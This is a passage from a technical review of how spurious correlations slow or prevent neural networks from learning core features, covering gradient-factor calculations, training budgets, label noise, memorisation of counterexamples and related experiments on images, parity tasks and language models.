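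As in Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the neurons divided into two groups, one with large core weights and small spurious weights, and the other with the opposite. The core group was larger when q was larger. The network kept the spurious feature even when the correlation was weak.

With 50 neurons and small q, the network's average output on counterexamples strongly favoured the wrong class. At larger q, the network eventually classified both groups of examples perfectly. Further simulations were run with d = 1,000 and with smaller initial weights. All of these results show individual training runs without error bars, so they illustrate the two outcomes but do not locate a boundary between them.

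In some of the runs, the spurious weights first grew exponentially and then shrank. LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that the weights overshoot the point where σ(γ) = 1 − q, after which the update changes sign. Their simplified calculation points instead to the growth of the core weight. If the core weight is zero, the spurious weight approaches that point steadily and never passes it. As the network learns XOR, its errors shrink on both the majority examples, which raise the spurious weight, and the minority examples, which lower it. Because there are more majority examples, their upward effect weakens more than the downward effect of the minority examples.

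The simplified calculation follows a single neuron with core weight u, spurious weight v and output weight a. Time τ is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The core weight grows at the rate

du/dτ = a²·[(1 − q)·E₁ + q·E₂]·u,

where E₁ is the error on a majority example and E₂ the error on a counterexample. LaBonte and Muthukumar also set |a| = v, because the proof shows that these two weights stay nearly equal in the last phase. The growth rate then follows in three steps.

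1. While u is still close to zero, the spurious output is |a|·v = v². It settles where σ(v²) = 1 − q, which gives v² = log((1 − q)/q). This is the same as the best spurious output in the two-part model, log(p/(1 − p)).

2. At that point, E₁ = q and E₂ = 1 − q. The expression in brackets is (1 − q)q + q(1 − q) = 2q(1 − q), with the majority and the counterexamples again contributing equally.

3. Since a² = v², the core weight grows exponentially at the rate R(q) = 2q(1 − q)·log((1 − q)/q).

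The rate is positive for every q between 0 and ½, so the core weight always overtakes the spurious weight in the end. The time this takes is log(v/u₀)/R(q), where u₀ is the core weight at the start. With the learning rate and initial weights of the main simulations, u₀ is about 0.001, which gives these estimates:

| p | q | Growth rate R(q) | Steps until the core weight overtakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
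| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 370 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1,700 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.014 | 11,400 |

(The count starts once the spurious weight has settled, which takes another 200 to 250 steps.)

The value in the first row is of the same order as the 500 steps in the simulations, which is about as much agreement as we can expect from a model of one neuron. The last row shows that someone who trained at p = 0.999 for 5,000 steps would see a core weight that was still tiny and could wrongly conclude that the network would never learn XOR.

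R(q) is the earlier gradient factor, 4p(1 − p), multiplied by half of log((1 − q)/q). The logarithm makes the slowdown at small q a little milder. The rate drops by a factor of about 4 when q falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and by a factor of about 7 when q falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

The same logarithm makes R(q) misleading when the correlation is weak, so R(q) is informative only for small q. The rate peaks at about 0.45 near q = 0.18, then falls to 0.19 at q = 0.4 and to zero at q = ½, where there is no spurious correlation. A network does not need a spurious correlation to learn XOR. The rate falls because the output weight is tied to the spurious weight. When the spurious feature is useless, v settles at zero, the output weight goes to zero with it, and a neuron with zero output weight receives no gradient. In a real network, a neuron's output weight can grow along with its core weight, and Glasgow's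 proof depends on this growth.

This simplified model also casts some doubt on 1/log d as the real boundary. If the initial weights are not too small, the core weight has to grow by a factor of about √d, which takes τ = log(d)/(2R). A run of C·log(d)/η steps is then long enough if R(q) is above 1/(2C). Whatever the value of d, this requires q to be above about 0.011 for C = 5 and about 0.0007 for C = 50. So in this model a network can fail to learn the core feature within the budget even if the share of counterexamples stays constant as d grows, a case the theorem does not cover. Training ten times as long lowers the share needed by a factor of about 16.

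All of these results are for networks with one hidden layer, trained on an endless supply of new examples. The inputs are made up of +1s and −1s, with one core feature and one spurious feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that their proof does not extend to training that reuses examples, which is how most image networks are trained.

### How a training budget creates a threshold

A calculation of our own, not a published result, shows how far a limited budget alone can produce an apparent threshold. Suppose that a network needs one unit of training time to learn the core feature without a spurious correlation, and 1/(4p(1 − p)) units with one. If the experimenter stops after B units, the network fails whenever p is above

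½·(1 + √(1 − 1/B)).

| Budget, in multiples of normal training time | Highest p at which the network still learns the core feature | Counterexamples per 10,000 examples at that p |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.854 | 1,464 |
| 10 | 0.974 | 257 |
| 100 | 0.9975 | 25 |

The network needs 5.3 units at p = 0.95, 8.6 at p = 0.97 and 12.8 at p = 0.98, so a budget of 10 is enough for the first two but not the third. A plot of final accuracy against p would be flat up to 0.97 and then drop, especially for a feature like parity that the network learns suddenly. The drop would come at 0.974 with this budget and at 0.9975 with ten times the budget, so it wouldn't show that the network loses the ability to learn the core feature at 0.974.

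The exact figures hold only if the slowdown stays constant throughout training. In the two-part model, it eases as the network learns the core feature, and the gradient factor rises towards the square root of 4p(1 − p). If the factor had this higher value from the start, a budget of 10 would be enough up to p = 0.9975 instead of 0.974. Either way, the apparent threshold moves towards 1 as the budget grows.

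An experimenter can use this movement to tell a slowdown from a real limit by running the same sweep with two training budgets. If the drop in accuracy moves to a higher p with longer training, the network was still learning. The decline in decoded accuracy on ColorMNIST between p = 0.95 and p = 0.995 could be either, because it comes from a single budget of five epochs. On a fixed dataset like ColorMNIST, the longer run would also need more images, because repeating the same few counterexamples gives the network more chances to memorise them.

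## Why does the damage begin at different strengths on different tasks?

The value of p at which a core feature starts to suffer depends not only on the length of training but also on how hard each feature is to learn and how reliably it predicts the label. At p = 0.8, the ColorMNIST network still encoded digits almost as well as a network trained without the correlation, but Hermann and Lampinen's bit-string network already relied more on the easier feature, although the harder one predicted the label more accurately.

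### A simple spurious feature does more harm than a complex one

Qiu and colleagues varied the complexity of the spurious feature while keeping the core feature the same. In their parity task, every string had 20 positions, so the core parity was always equally hard to learn on its own. The simpler the spurious parity was, the longer the delay in learning the core parity, but some delay remained even when the two were almost equally complex. The effect of complexity was clearer with staircase functions.

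The gradient factor 4p(1 − p) does not depend on complexity. Once a network has fitted the spurious feature, a two-input parity slows core learning by the same factor as an eight-input one. Complexity changes when the slowdown starts. Suppose that the core feature takes time T to learn without the correlation, and that the network fits the spurious feature at time τ. If core learning runs at full speed until τ and at 4p(1 − p) of that speed afterwards, the total time is

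τ + (T − τ) / (4p(1 − p)).

| Spurious feature fitted at | Total time at p = 0.9 | Total time at p = 0.95 | p at which the time doubles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| almost 0 | 2.8 T | 5.3 T | 0.85 |
| 0.5 T | 1.9 T | 3.1 T | 0.91 |
| 0.9 T | 1.2 T | 1.4 T | 0.98 |

This estimate is rough because networks fit the spurious feature gradually, and sooner when p is higher. But it shows how the same mechanism can double the training time at p = 0.85 on one task and not until p = 0.98 on another.

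The formula for the initial gradients, from the previous section, also depends on relative complexity. With a core parity of ten inputs, a spurious parity of four inputs has the larger gradient as soon as p is slightly above 0.5. For six inputs the crossing is between 0.62 and 0.68, and for eight it is between 0.82 and 0.89. (As before, the ranges come from strings of 19 and 21 positions.)

For images, Qiu and colleagues set p = 0.95 and paired the core feature, cars versus trucks, with three spurious features of increasing difficulty: the digits 0 versus 1, the digits 7 versus 9, and dresses versus coats. The harder the spurious feature was, the less it lowered final accuracy. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to the choice of spurious feature. They often already encode the core feature when this training starts, so the spurious feature has less of a head start.

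Two harder tasks show that a complex spurious feature can still do a lot of damage. One used a 14-term staircase as the core feature and a 10-term staircase as the spurious one, with 60,000 training examples. The other used photographs of cats and dogs as the core feature and cars and trucks as the spurious one. The table converts the published correlations into accuracy on balanced test data.

| Core and spurious features | p | Trained without the correlation (%) | Trained with it (%) | The same after refitting the last layer (%) |
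| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14-term and 10-term staircases | 0.9 | 88 | 78 | 81 |
| Cats or dogs, and cars or trucks | 0.95 | 85 | 69 | 78 |

Refitting the last layer on balanced data recovered about a third of the loss on the staircases and about half on the photographs. The remaining loss, around 7 points on each task, suggests a degraded representation, although the refitting itself may account for some of it. But when Kirichenko and colleagues paired cars and trucks with simple digits at p = 0.95, decoded accuracy almost matched the optimum. This difference doesn't show that complex spurious features harm the representation more than simple ones, because cats and dogs are hard to tell apart, and a core feature that is hard to learn from the available images leaves more room for damage.

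When the two features are close in complexity, the network learns them at the same time. This is a problem for methods that look for counterexamples among the mistakes of a briefly trained network. On both hard tasks, the overlap (intersection divided by union) between the examples these methods selected and the true counterexamples stayed below 0.5. Giving the selected examples more weight in a second round of training produced worst-group accuracies of only 42% and 53%.

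### When the labels contradict the core feature

In the experiments so far, the core feature usually determined the label without error. Real labels contain mistakes, and Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, showed that these mistakes can change which feature a network learns. In their model, the label y is a number that depends on the core input x₁, and the spurious input x₂ depends on the label:

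- y = x₁β + ε_core
- x₂ = yγ + ε_spu in training, and x₂ = ε_spu at test time.

The vectors β and γ have length one. The core noise ε_core, which is the part of the label that the core feature cannot explain, has variance a², and each component of the spurious noise ε_spu has variance b². A two-layer linear network learns to predict y from unlimited training data. A new last layer is then fitted to test data, where the spurious input carries no information about y.

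A simple case shows why refitting may not be enough.

1. The training loss is lowest when the network gives the core feature a weight of α = b²/(a² + b²) and the spurious feature a weight of 1 − α. Each feature can average out some of the other's noise, so the best predictor uses both.

2. Suppose that the representation contains only this mixture. At test time its core part is too small by a factor of α, so the new last layer has to multiply the mixture by 1/α to restore it.

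3. This also multiplies the spurious noise, which ends up at (1 − α)/α = a²/b² times its original size. The expected squared error is then a² + a⁴/b², or a²(1 + a²/b²).

The lowest possible error is a². The error after refitting is 25% above this minimum if the core noise has half the standard deviation of the spurious noise, and twice the minimum if the two are equal. The new layer can do somewhat better by scaling up the mixture less, so the formula is an upper limit. Ye and colleagues proved that the same limit holds after long training when the core noise is smaller than the spurious noise. For larger core noise, they proved a lower limit on the error, which can be as high as 1 + a²/(2b²) times the minimum, depending on the weights the network has learned.

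The second step of this argument is the most likely to fail for other networks. If the core and spurious features are in separate neurons, as in the parity experiments, a new last layer can drop the spurious neurons without amplifying their noise.

For features with two values, the spurious noise corresponds to the minority share, q, and the core noise to the share of labels that contradict the core feature. The core noise is zero in the original Waterbirds data, so it is below q for any p below 1. But if 10% of the labels contradict the core feature and p = 0.95, the spurious feature predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. If the errors are independent, the two features disagree in 14% of the examples (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05), and the label matches the spurious feature in 68% of those.

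Ye and colleagues tested this on Dominoes images of cars and trucks joined to digits. They set the core noise and the spurious noise separately to 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20%, and trained a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet on each of the 25 combinations. They then refitted the last layer and compared the result with refitting on the original ImageNet features. Training improved decoded accuracy by up to 6.7 points when the core noise was below the spurious noise. The gain shrank as the core noise rose or the spurious noise fell, and it became a loss of up to 12 points when the core noise was the larger of the two.

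Wrong labels alone do not explain this loss. With the core noise held fixed, making the digit more reliable also made the features worse.

On Waterbirds, Ye and colleagues kept p at 0.95 and changed some of the labels. They compared ordinary training with features extracted from the pretrained network by principal component analysis, which ignores labels. In a third network, they set a quarter of the features with the same method, froze them, and trained the rest.

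| Core noise (%) | Ordinary training (%) | Features extracted without labels (%) | A quarter of the features frozen (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95.0 | 93.2 | 94.5 |
| 2 | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| 4 | 92.8 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| 6 | 90.8 | 93.0 | 92.8 |
| 8 | 88.5 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| 10 | 87.6 | 93.1 | 92.4 |

(The figures are decoded accuracies on the worse of the two backgrounds, so they are not comparable with the four-group figures in earlier sections.)

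The labels used for refitting were also noisy, but the middle column hardly changes, so this noise did little harm. Most of the decline in the first column must therefore come from training the features. Freezing a quarter of the features prevented most of the decline, which suggests that ordinary training had overwritten useful information about the birds.

Ordinary training began to do harm at a core noise of 6%, just above the spurious noise of 5%, which fits the theory. The boundary is different on CelebA. Ye and colleagues removed most of the non-blond women to bring p to about 0.94, and training still improved the features by half a point at a core noise of 10%, compared with 2.5 points with clean labels. Comparing the two noise levels predicts the direction of the change better than it predicts the exact point at which training becomes harmful.

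### When the core feature varies more from image to image

Inputs can also be noisy. Handwritten digits of the same class vary in shape, while a colour can look almost the same in every image. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, measured this variation with a *noise-to-signal ratio*, R = σ/‖v‖, where ‖v‖ is the size of a feature and σ is how much it varies. (A different Yang and colleagues studied rare patterns.) In their model, each input is the sum of a core feature v_c, a spurious feature v_s and random noise.

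Hu and colleagues had proved in 2020 that a wide network with one hidden layer behaves almost like a linear model at the start of training. Yang and colleagues built on this result to show how fast each feature gains influence. For two equally common classes and two equally common values of the spurious feature, the contributions of the features to the output grow in proportion to

- ‖v_c‖² for the core feature, and
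- (2p − 1)‖v_s‖² for the spurious feature.

The early influence of the spurious feature therefore grows linearly with the correlation coefficient, 2p − 1. It exceeds that of the core feature if (2p − 1)‖v_s‖² is greater than ‖v_c‖². This is Fazla and Hashemi's condition for which feature is learned first, with each feature's strength defined as its squared size.

A second theorem covers the moment when this nearly linear phase ends. By then, the contribution of the core feature to the output on majority examples is at most about

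√2·R_s/R_c,

where the correct output has size 1. If the spurious feature has a tenth of the core feature's noise-to-signal ratio, the core feature contributes at most 0.14. If the ratios are equal, the limit is 1.41, which rules out nothing. The spurious ratio therefore has to be well below the core ratio before the theorem guarantees that the network mostly ignores the core feature.

The theorem also requires the number of counterexamples to grow more slowly than the training set, so that their share shrinks towards zero. It therefore covers correlations close to perfect, but not a fixed p such as 0.95. Yang and colleagues illustrated the theorem with a small image network trained on coloured digits at p = 0.995. For the first two epochs, the network's output on the majority images of a class depended almost entirely on their colour. Both theorems describe only the output, so neither shows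 that the core feature is missing from the hidden layer.

### How predictive a feature is, and how available

A feature's complexity and size both affect how easily a network can extract it from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues call this ease the feature's *availability* and distinguish it from its *predictivity*, the probability that the feature indicates the correct label. The spurious feature's predictivity is p. When a feature is more available, a network is more likely to use it than its predictivity alone would justify.

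To control the two separately, they generated a core value and a spurious value for each example and embedded both in an input of 100 numbers. They changed availability in two ways. *Amplification* multiplies a feature by a constant to make it larger in the input. *Nesting* passes it through random non-linear layers, which a network has to undo to recover the original value.

They then measured how much more a trained network relied on the spurious feature than the statistically best classifier did. This comparison matters because some reliance on a spurious feature can be optimal when the core feature is imperfect. They calculated a classifier's reliance from its answers on a grid of n test points, as

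(2/n)·( |Σ ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(z_c)| ),

where ŷ is the predicted class, +1 or −1, and z_s and z_c are the spurious and core values. The *shortcut bias* is the network's reliance minus that of the best classifier. It is zero if the network weighs the two features as it should.

The core feature correctly predicted the label 90% of the time throughout. When the spurious feature was equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever feature was amplified. With enough amplification, they relied more on the spurious feature even when it was less predictive. At p = 0.85 and an amplification of 64, this bias increased with network depth. Making the core feature more nested than the spurious one also increased it. Linear networks were relatively unbiased.

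The same effect appeared in images of a circle and a square, where the circle's colour was the spurious feature and the square's colour was the core feature. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it was larger than the square, even when the circle's colour predicted the label less reliably. This may help explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

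Hermann and colleagues also derived how the two properties trade off in a very wide network with one hidden layer. They asked how strongly the learned function depends on the scale of each feature. In a linear network, the two features always have equal influence by this measure. With the common ReLU activation, which sets negative values to zero, the feature with the larger product a·μ has more influence. Here a is its amplification and μ is the distance of each class average from zero, so that its predictivity is Φ(μ), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution as before. For a core feature that is right 90% of the time, this gives the following crossing points:

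| Amplification of the spurious feature relative to the core feature | p above which the spurious feature has more influence |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.55 |

Doubling the size of the spurious feature shifts the crossing point substantially, but these numbers are not thresholds for real networks. The derivation assumes that the features vary little within each class and approximates the network's exact formula with a quadratic. The difference in influence appears only in the ninth derivative, so the theorem gives its direction but does not imply that it is large.

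The result for linear networks does not necessarily conflict with that of Yang and colleagues, whose nearly linear network favours the larger feature. Their condition describes the start of training, when the network learns a larger feature faster, whereas the result for linear networks describes the function that the network finally learns.

On Waterbirds, Hermann and colleagues kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on birds against mismatched backgrounds fell much more than it would have for the statistically best classifier. They then made the background less available by enlarging the bird or by removing patches of the background or its colour. Each change improved accuracy on the mismatched images, even though the background remained equally predictive. These experiments measured what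 the networks used, so the gains could come from a better representation of the bird or from less weight on the background.

### Which of two text features a language model uses

A forum post from 2026 extends the comparison to language models. It compares 37 features of text, including a passage's language, whether it contains code, whether it is in capital letters and whether it makes false claims. Each comparison used two features that both predicted the label perfectly, so p was 1. For example, one class contained Spanish passages with code and the other contained English prose. The classifier was then tested on Spanish prose and English passages with code to see whether it followed the language or the code.

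The author tested 663 pairs of features, each with the correlation running in both directions, on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. One classifier was the whole model, fine-tuned to output the label, and another was a linear probe fitted to the original model's activations, averaged over the passage. The author then gave each feature a strength score, like a chess rating, chosen so that the difference between two scores predicted how decisively one feature would win over the other.

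The scores predicted the winner of a pair left out of the fit 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. If one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first nearly always beat the third. Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest.

For the probes, a feature's strength closely followed how far it moved the average activation. A simple calculation explains why. Suppose that one feature shifts the average by +u or −u and the other by +v or −v. The two training classes then have averages u + v and −u − v, and a strongly regularised probe points roughly along u + v. On a test passage where the features disagree, with average u − v, its score is

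(u + v)·(u − v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖².

The feature with the larger shift dominates, much as the more amplified feature did in the synthetic data. Fine-tuning followed the size of the shift less closely. Its ranking of the features had a correlation of only 0.63 with the probes' ranking, so fine-tuning does not always use a feature that a probe picks up easily. Stating in the prompt which feature to classify usually moved the fine-tuned model towards that feature, but barely affected the probe.

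The results need independent confirmation. An automated research system did much of the work, and the author thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but gives the overall picture about an 80% chance of being right. The scores measure only which feature determines the answer. Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, so the other feature remains as decodable as before, but fine-tuning could weaken that feature without affecting the scores.

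## How many counterexamples are needed, and does their share or their number matter?

The share and the number of counterexamples both matter. The share, q, determines how fast a network learns the core feature. The number, m, affects whether it learns a general rule, because a network that repeatedly sees the same few counterexamples can memorise them individually. The number needed depends heavily on the task, ranging from none to hundreds in experiments with pretrained language models.

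If every training example is new, only the share of counterexamples matters, because the network never sees a memorised example again. With fixed training sets, the number can matter too, and the set with the larger share can have the smaller number. Suppose one training set has 50 counterexamples among 1,000 images, another has 100 among 100,000, and a network trains on each for 10,000 steps of 64 images.

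| | 50 in 1,000 | 100 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of counterexamples, q | 5% | 0.1% |
| Gradient factor, 4p(1 − p) | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| Average number of counterexamples per step | 3.2 | 0.064 |
| Times the network sees each counterexample | 640 | 6.4 |

The larger set has twice as many counterexamples, but its initial push towards the core feature is only about a fiftieth as strong. The smaller set's push is strong, but the network trains on each of the set's 50 counterexamples 640 times, which gives it ample opportunity to memorise them.

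### A race between learning and memorising

A simple linear model (our own calculation, not a published result) separates the two effects. Suppose each input has three parts. The core part has size c and always has the same sign as the label. The spurious part has the sign of the spurious feature and is so large that the network fits it almost at once. The third part is random detail with squared size ν, which differs in every example, so the network can use it to tell examples apart.

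Let C be the network's output from the core part, S its output from the spurious part, and a its output from the memorised detail of a counterexample. On a training counterexample, the total output in favour of the correct class is C − S + a. On a new counterexample, the memorised detail does not help, so the output is C − S.

1. Each training step raises C in proportion to c² times the average error over the whole training set of n examples. It raises a in proportion to ν/n times the error on that one counterexample.

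2. When S is at its best value, the errors on the majority add up to the same total as the errors on the counterexamples. The average error is therefore 2m/n times the error on a single counterexample.

3. C therefore grows 2mc²/ν times as fast as a. The size of the training set cancels out, so the balance between learning the core feature and memorising depends on the number of counterexamples and not on their share.

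4. The speed does depend on the share. At first C grows at the rate 2c²q(1 − q), which contains the same slowdown as the gradient factor.

Memorising also has a side effect. Once the network has memorised the counterexamples, their errors no longer hold down the weight on the spurious feature, so S grows as well. After long training, S is close to

½·log(p/q) + ½·a·(1 − q/p),

and the network classifies new counterexamples correctly only if

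m > (ν/4c²)·(1 − q/p).

When q is small, the right-hand side is close to a fixed number, ν/4c². The network needs to learn the core feature only once but has to memorise each counterexample separately, so memorising is easier when there are few enough counterexamples.

If ν is 100 times c², about 25 counterexamples are enough, and both training sets eventually succeed. The set with 100 counterexamples in 100,000 needs about 45 times as many steps as the set with 50, but fewer than half as many passes through the data, because each of its passes has 100 times as many steps. If ν is 250 times c², about 60 counterexamples are needed, so the set with 50 never succeeds. The set with 100 can still succeed, but it needs about 5,000 times as many steps as before, so in practice it would fail too.

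The model's core feature is a ready-made input, whereas a real network may have to build the feature over several layers. The model's random details also never resemble one another. Its numbers therefore mean little for image networks, but it gives a reason to expect that a large share of counterexamples can't always make up for a small number of them, or a large number for a small share.

### Parity and staircase functions with limited data

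Qiu and colleagues trained networks on their parity and staircase tasks with either a continuous supply of new strings or fixed training sets. At p = 0.99, the fixed set of 40,000 strings contains about 400 counterexamples. A network with the continuous supply has seen that many after four epochs and keeps getting new ones, while a network on the fixed set sees the same 400 again and, as described earlier, ends up much less accurate.

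In another set of runs, Qiu and colleagues trained on 20,000 strings and varied the complexity of the spurious parity. Many runs ended with low accuracy on the core parity, and this accuracy depended heavily on the random initial weights. The share and number of counterexamples therefore did not fully determine whether a network learned the core feature, at least for a function that networks learn as suddenly as parity.

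For the staircase functions, a higher p again lowered final accuracy when data were limited. In separate staircase runs with 60,000 strings, Qiu and colleagues held p at 0.9 and varied only the complexity of the spurious feature. They conclude that a spurious feature increases both the data and the training time a network needs. However, they used the three training set sizes for different tasks or sweeps, so comparing them does not show how much increasing m would help at a fixed q.

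Pretraining reduced the need for counterexamples. On stacked images with cars and trucks as the core feature, networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to a high p than those trained from random weights. The dataset has only 10,000 photographs of cars and trucks, so p = 0.99 would leave about 100 counterexamples if training used all of them.

Correcting the last layer takes fewer balanced examples than learning the core feature. When Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer of a network trained on a difficult staircase task, the first small amount of balanced data brought the largest gain. One reason is that the best spurious output, log(p/q), falls fastest when q is small. Raising q from 1% to 5% lowers it from 4.6 to 2.9, but raising q from 20% to 24% lowers it only from 1.4 to 1.2.

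### Why a larger network can do worse on minority groups

A network needs spare capacity to memorise its counterexamples, so its size should matter too. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) tested models well beyond the size needed to fit every training example. Increasing model size in this range lowered average test error but could raise error on minority groups. In simulations and experiments on two image datasets, this effect depended on the proportions of the majority and minority groups and on how clean a signal the spurious feature provides.

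The training set in the simulations always had 3,000 examples, so lowering the majority fraction from 95% to 90% doubled both the number of counterexamples, from 150 to 300, and their share, from 5% to 10%. Varying the majority fraction in this way therefore cannot separate the effect of number from the effect of share.

The main experiments on model size are more informative, because they gave the minority groups extra weight in the loss. Extra weight makes the counterexamples contribute as much to the gradient as if they were common, but it doesn't create any new ones. Large models still did badly on minority groups, which suggests that the counterexamples' small contribution was not the only problem. The linear model above behaves the same way. Extra weight removes the slow start, but it speeds up memorising as much as learning the core feature, so the ratio in step 3 stays the same.

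The paper's explanation is that large models favour solutions that require memorising fewer examples. This puts the core feature at a disadvantage when it is noisy. Suppose a rule based on the core feature gets 15% of 3,000 training examples wrong, and 10% of the examples are counterexamples. A model that relies on the core feature must memorise 450 examples, while one that relies on the spurious feature must memorise only the 300 counterexamples.

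In this example the share of counterexamples matters, even though the training set is fixed. With ten times as much data in the same proportions, the model would have to memorise 4,500 examples if it used the core feature and 3,000 if it used the spurious one, so the spurious feature would still require less memorisation. In the linear model, where the core feature had no noise, a larger number of counterexamples could make the model favour the core feature. Whether more data in the same proportions helps therefore depends partly on how reliably the core feature can be read from the input.

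The follow-up paper also tested *subsampling*, which keeps all of the smallest group and discards examples from the others until all the groups are the same size. In the example above, subsampling keeps the 300 counterexamples and 300 of the majority. A model that uses the core feature now has to memorise only 90 examples, while one that uses the spurious feature still has to memorise 300. In large models, subsampling achieved low error on the minority groups, where giving them extra weight had failed.

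Of the experiments discussed here, this experiment comes closest to holding m fixed while q changes. On Waterbirds, however, the number of counterexamples falls from 240 to 112, because the smallest group has 56 images and subsampling cuts every group to that size, leaving 224 images. If a model does better when trained on these 224 images than on all 4,795, the higher share of counterexamples must have helped, since the model had fewer than half as many of them.

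The paper measured only test errors, not what the representations contained.

### Where do networks store memorised examples?

If networks memorise counterexamples, it should be possible to damage that memory without damaging anything else. You, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, using a pretrained ResNet-50 fine-tuned on Waterbirds by ordinary training. For each group of images, they found the channels (sets of weights that each produce one feature map) with the largest gradient of the loss. They then set the top one, two or three to zero and measured how much accuracy on the training images changed.

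| Group | Training images | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 97.3 | 97.0 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 47.8 | 35.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6 | 57.0 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 97.6 | 96.3 |

Removing up to three channels changed training accuracy by as much as 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups, but by at most 2.15 in the majority groups. Choosing the channels with the largest weights gave similar results, as did replacing the chosen channels with small random values. You et al. conclude that a small set of "critical neurons" memorises the minority examples, while the majority examples depend on the network as a whole.

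These percentages exaggerate the difference between the groups because the minority groups are so small. A change of 11.96 points among the 184 landbirds on water is 22 images. A change of 2.15 points is about 23 images in the smaller majority group and about 75 in the larger one. The removed channels may therefore have affected at least as many majority images as minority images.

The network's predictions for many of the minority images were also uncertain to begin with, since it classified only about half of the landbirds on water correctly. Any disturbance can easily flip the prediction for an image close to the decision boundary, whether or not the network has memorised that image.

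Better evidence comes from changing the critical channels, which lowered accuracy on the minority training images but left accuracy on minority test images relatively stable. If the channels had encoded a general rule about birds, both accuracies should have fallen.

However, this network had memorised little. You et al. describe minority groups as having high training accuracy but low test accuracy, but here their training accuracy was only 48% and 70%. That was 12 or 13 points above test accuracy in each group, a gap equivalent to about 29 of their 240 images. Most of the error rate on these groups at test was already present in training. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa et al. trained in 2019, which fitted every training image, would be a better place to look for memorised counterexamples.

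You and colleagues then fine-tuned the network so that its representations matched those of a copy without its critical channels. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.8 on CelebA. For a small vision transformer, another type of image network, it rose by 23.8 and 9.5 points. They take this as further evidence that memorisation plays a role. But the fine-tuning also replaced the usual classification loss and added a loss that compares pairs of altered images. The choice of classification loss alone affected the size of the gain, so the improvement does not isolate the effect of removing memorised information.

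Researchers also disagree about where in a network memorised information is stored. *FairDropout* (2025) cites early work that found memorisation mainly in the later layers, and a 2023 study that found it at any depth. The critical channels in You and colleagues' network were spread over several of the earlier layers. To improve accuracy on minority groups, *FairDropout* directs memorised information into chosen neurons and switches those neurons off at test time.

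Neither the share nor the number of counterexamples varied in You and colleagues' experiments, so they cannot show how many it takes before a network stops memorising and learns a rule. A direct test would need at least four training sets:

| Training images | Counterexamples at q = 1% | Counterexamples at q = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If only the share matters, the two sets in each column should give the same result after the same number of training steps. If only the number matters, the two sets with 1,000 counterexamples should match. None of the studies in this section made this comparison. To find out how well networks learn the core feature, researchers would also have to measure decoded accuracy for all four sets.

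### Counterexample rates in language models

Some language models need no counterexamples to prefer the core feature, while others need hundreds. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) explained this difference by how easily a model can extract each feature.

They began with a known failure of BERT. After training on MultiNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier, it treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying that the judge followed the lawyer. In MultiNLI, the first sentence usually implies the second if it contains all of the second sentence's words, but about 10% of such pairs in the training data are counterexamples. Other researchers had decoded who does what to whom from the pretrained BERT with over 90% accuracy, so the model had access to the information it needed.

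Lovering and colleagues varied the rate of counterexamples. They started with training sets in which half the examples had both the core and the spurious feature and half had neither, then introduced examples with only the spurious feature, at rates from 0 to 50%. The spurious feature disagrees with the label only in these examples, so their rate equals q. They ran one version with 200,000 artificial sequences and another with 2,000 English sentences.

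| q | Counterexamples in 2,000 sentences | Counterexamples in 200,000 sequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2 | 200 |
| 1% | 20 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 200 | 20,000 |
| 20% | 400 | 40,000 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 100,000 |

The two columns have the same shares of counterexamples but numbers that differ by a factor of 100. Comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of number, because the networks and tasks also differed. The experiments on artificial sequences trained a small recurrent network from scratch, while those on sentences mostly used large pretrained models. Within each column, q and m again rise together.

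Each artificial sequence had ten numbers, and the spurious feature was whether the number 2 appeared. Lovering and colleagues used *minimum description length* to measure how hard each feature was to extract. This is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs, using a classifier that improves as more labels arrive. If a feature is easy to extract, the classifier soon predicts most of the labels, so few bits are needed.

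The spurious feature needed about 400 bits. When the core feature was whether the number 1 appeared, the core feature needed about 300 bits, and 200 counterexamples in 200,000 were enough for the network to make no errors. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers were equal, it needed about 400,000 bits. Guessing would have needed only 200,000, so the classifiers were often confidently wrong. With this core feature, the network still followed the spurious feature when counterexamples made up a large part of the training set. Even 5% of this set is 10,000 examples, so a large number of counterexamples does not guarantee success.

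The kind of counterexample also matters. The training sets never included the core feature without the spurious one, so the rule "both features are present" fitted them as well as the correct rule. In the artificial task, networks that recognised the core feature alongside the spurious one did not always recognise it alone. Waterbirds does not have this gap, because its counterexamples include both landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

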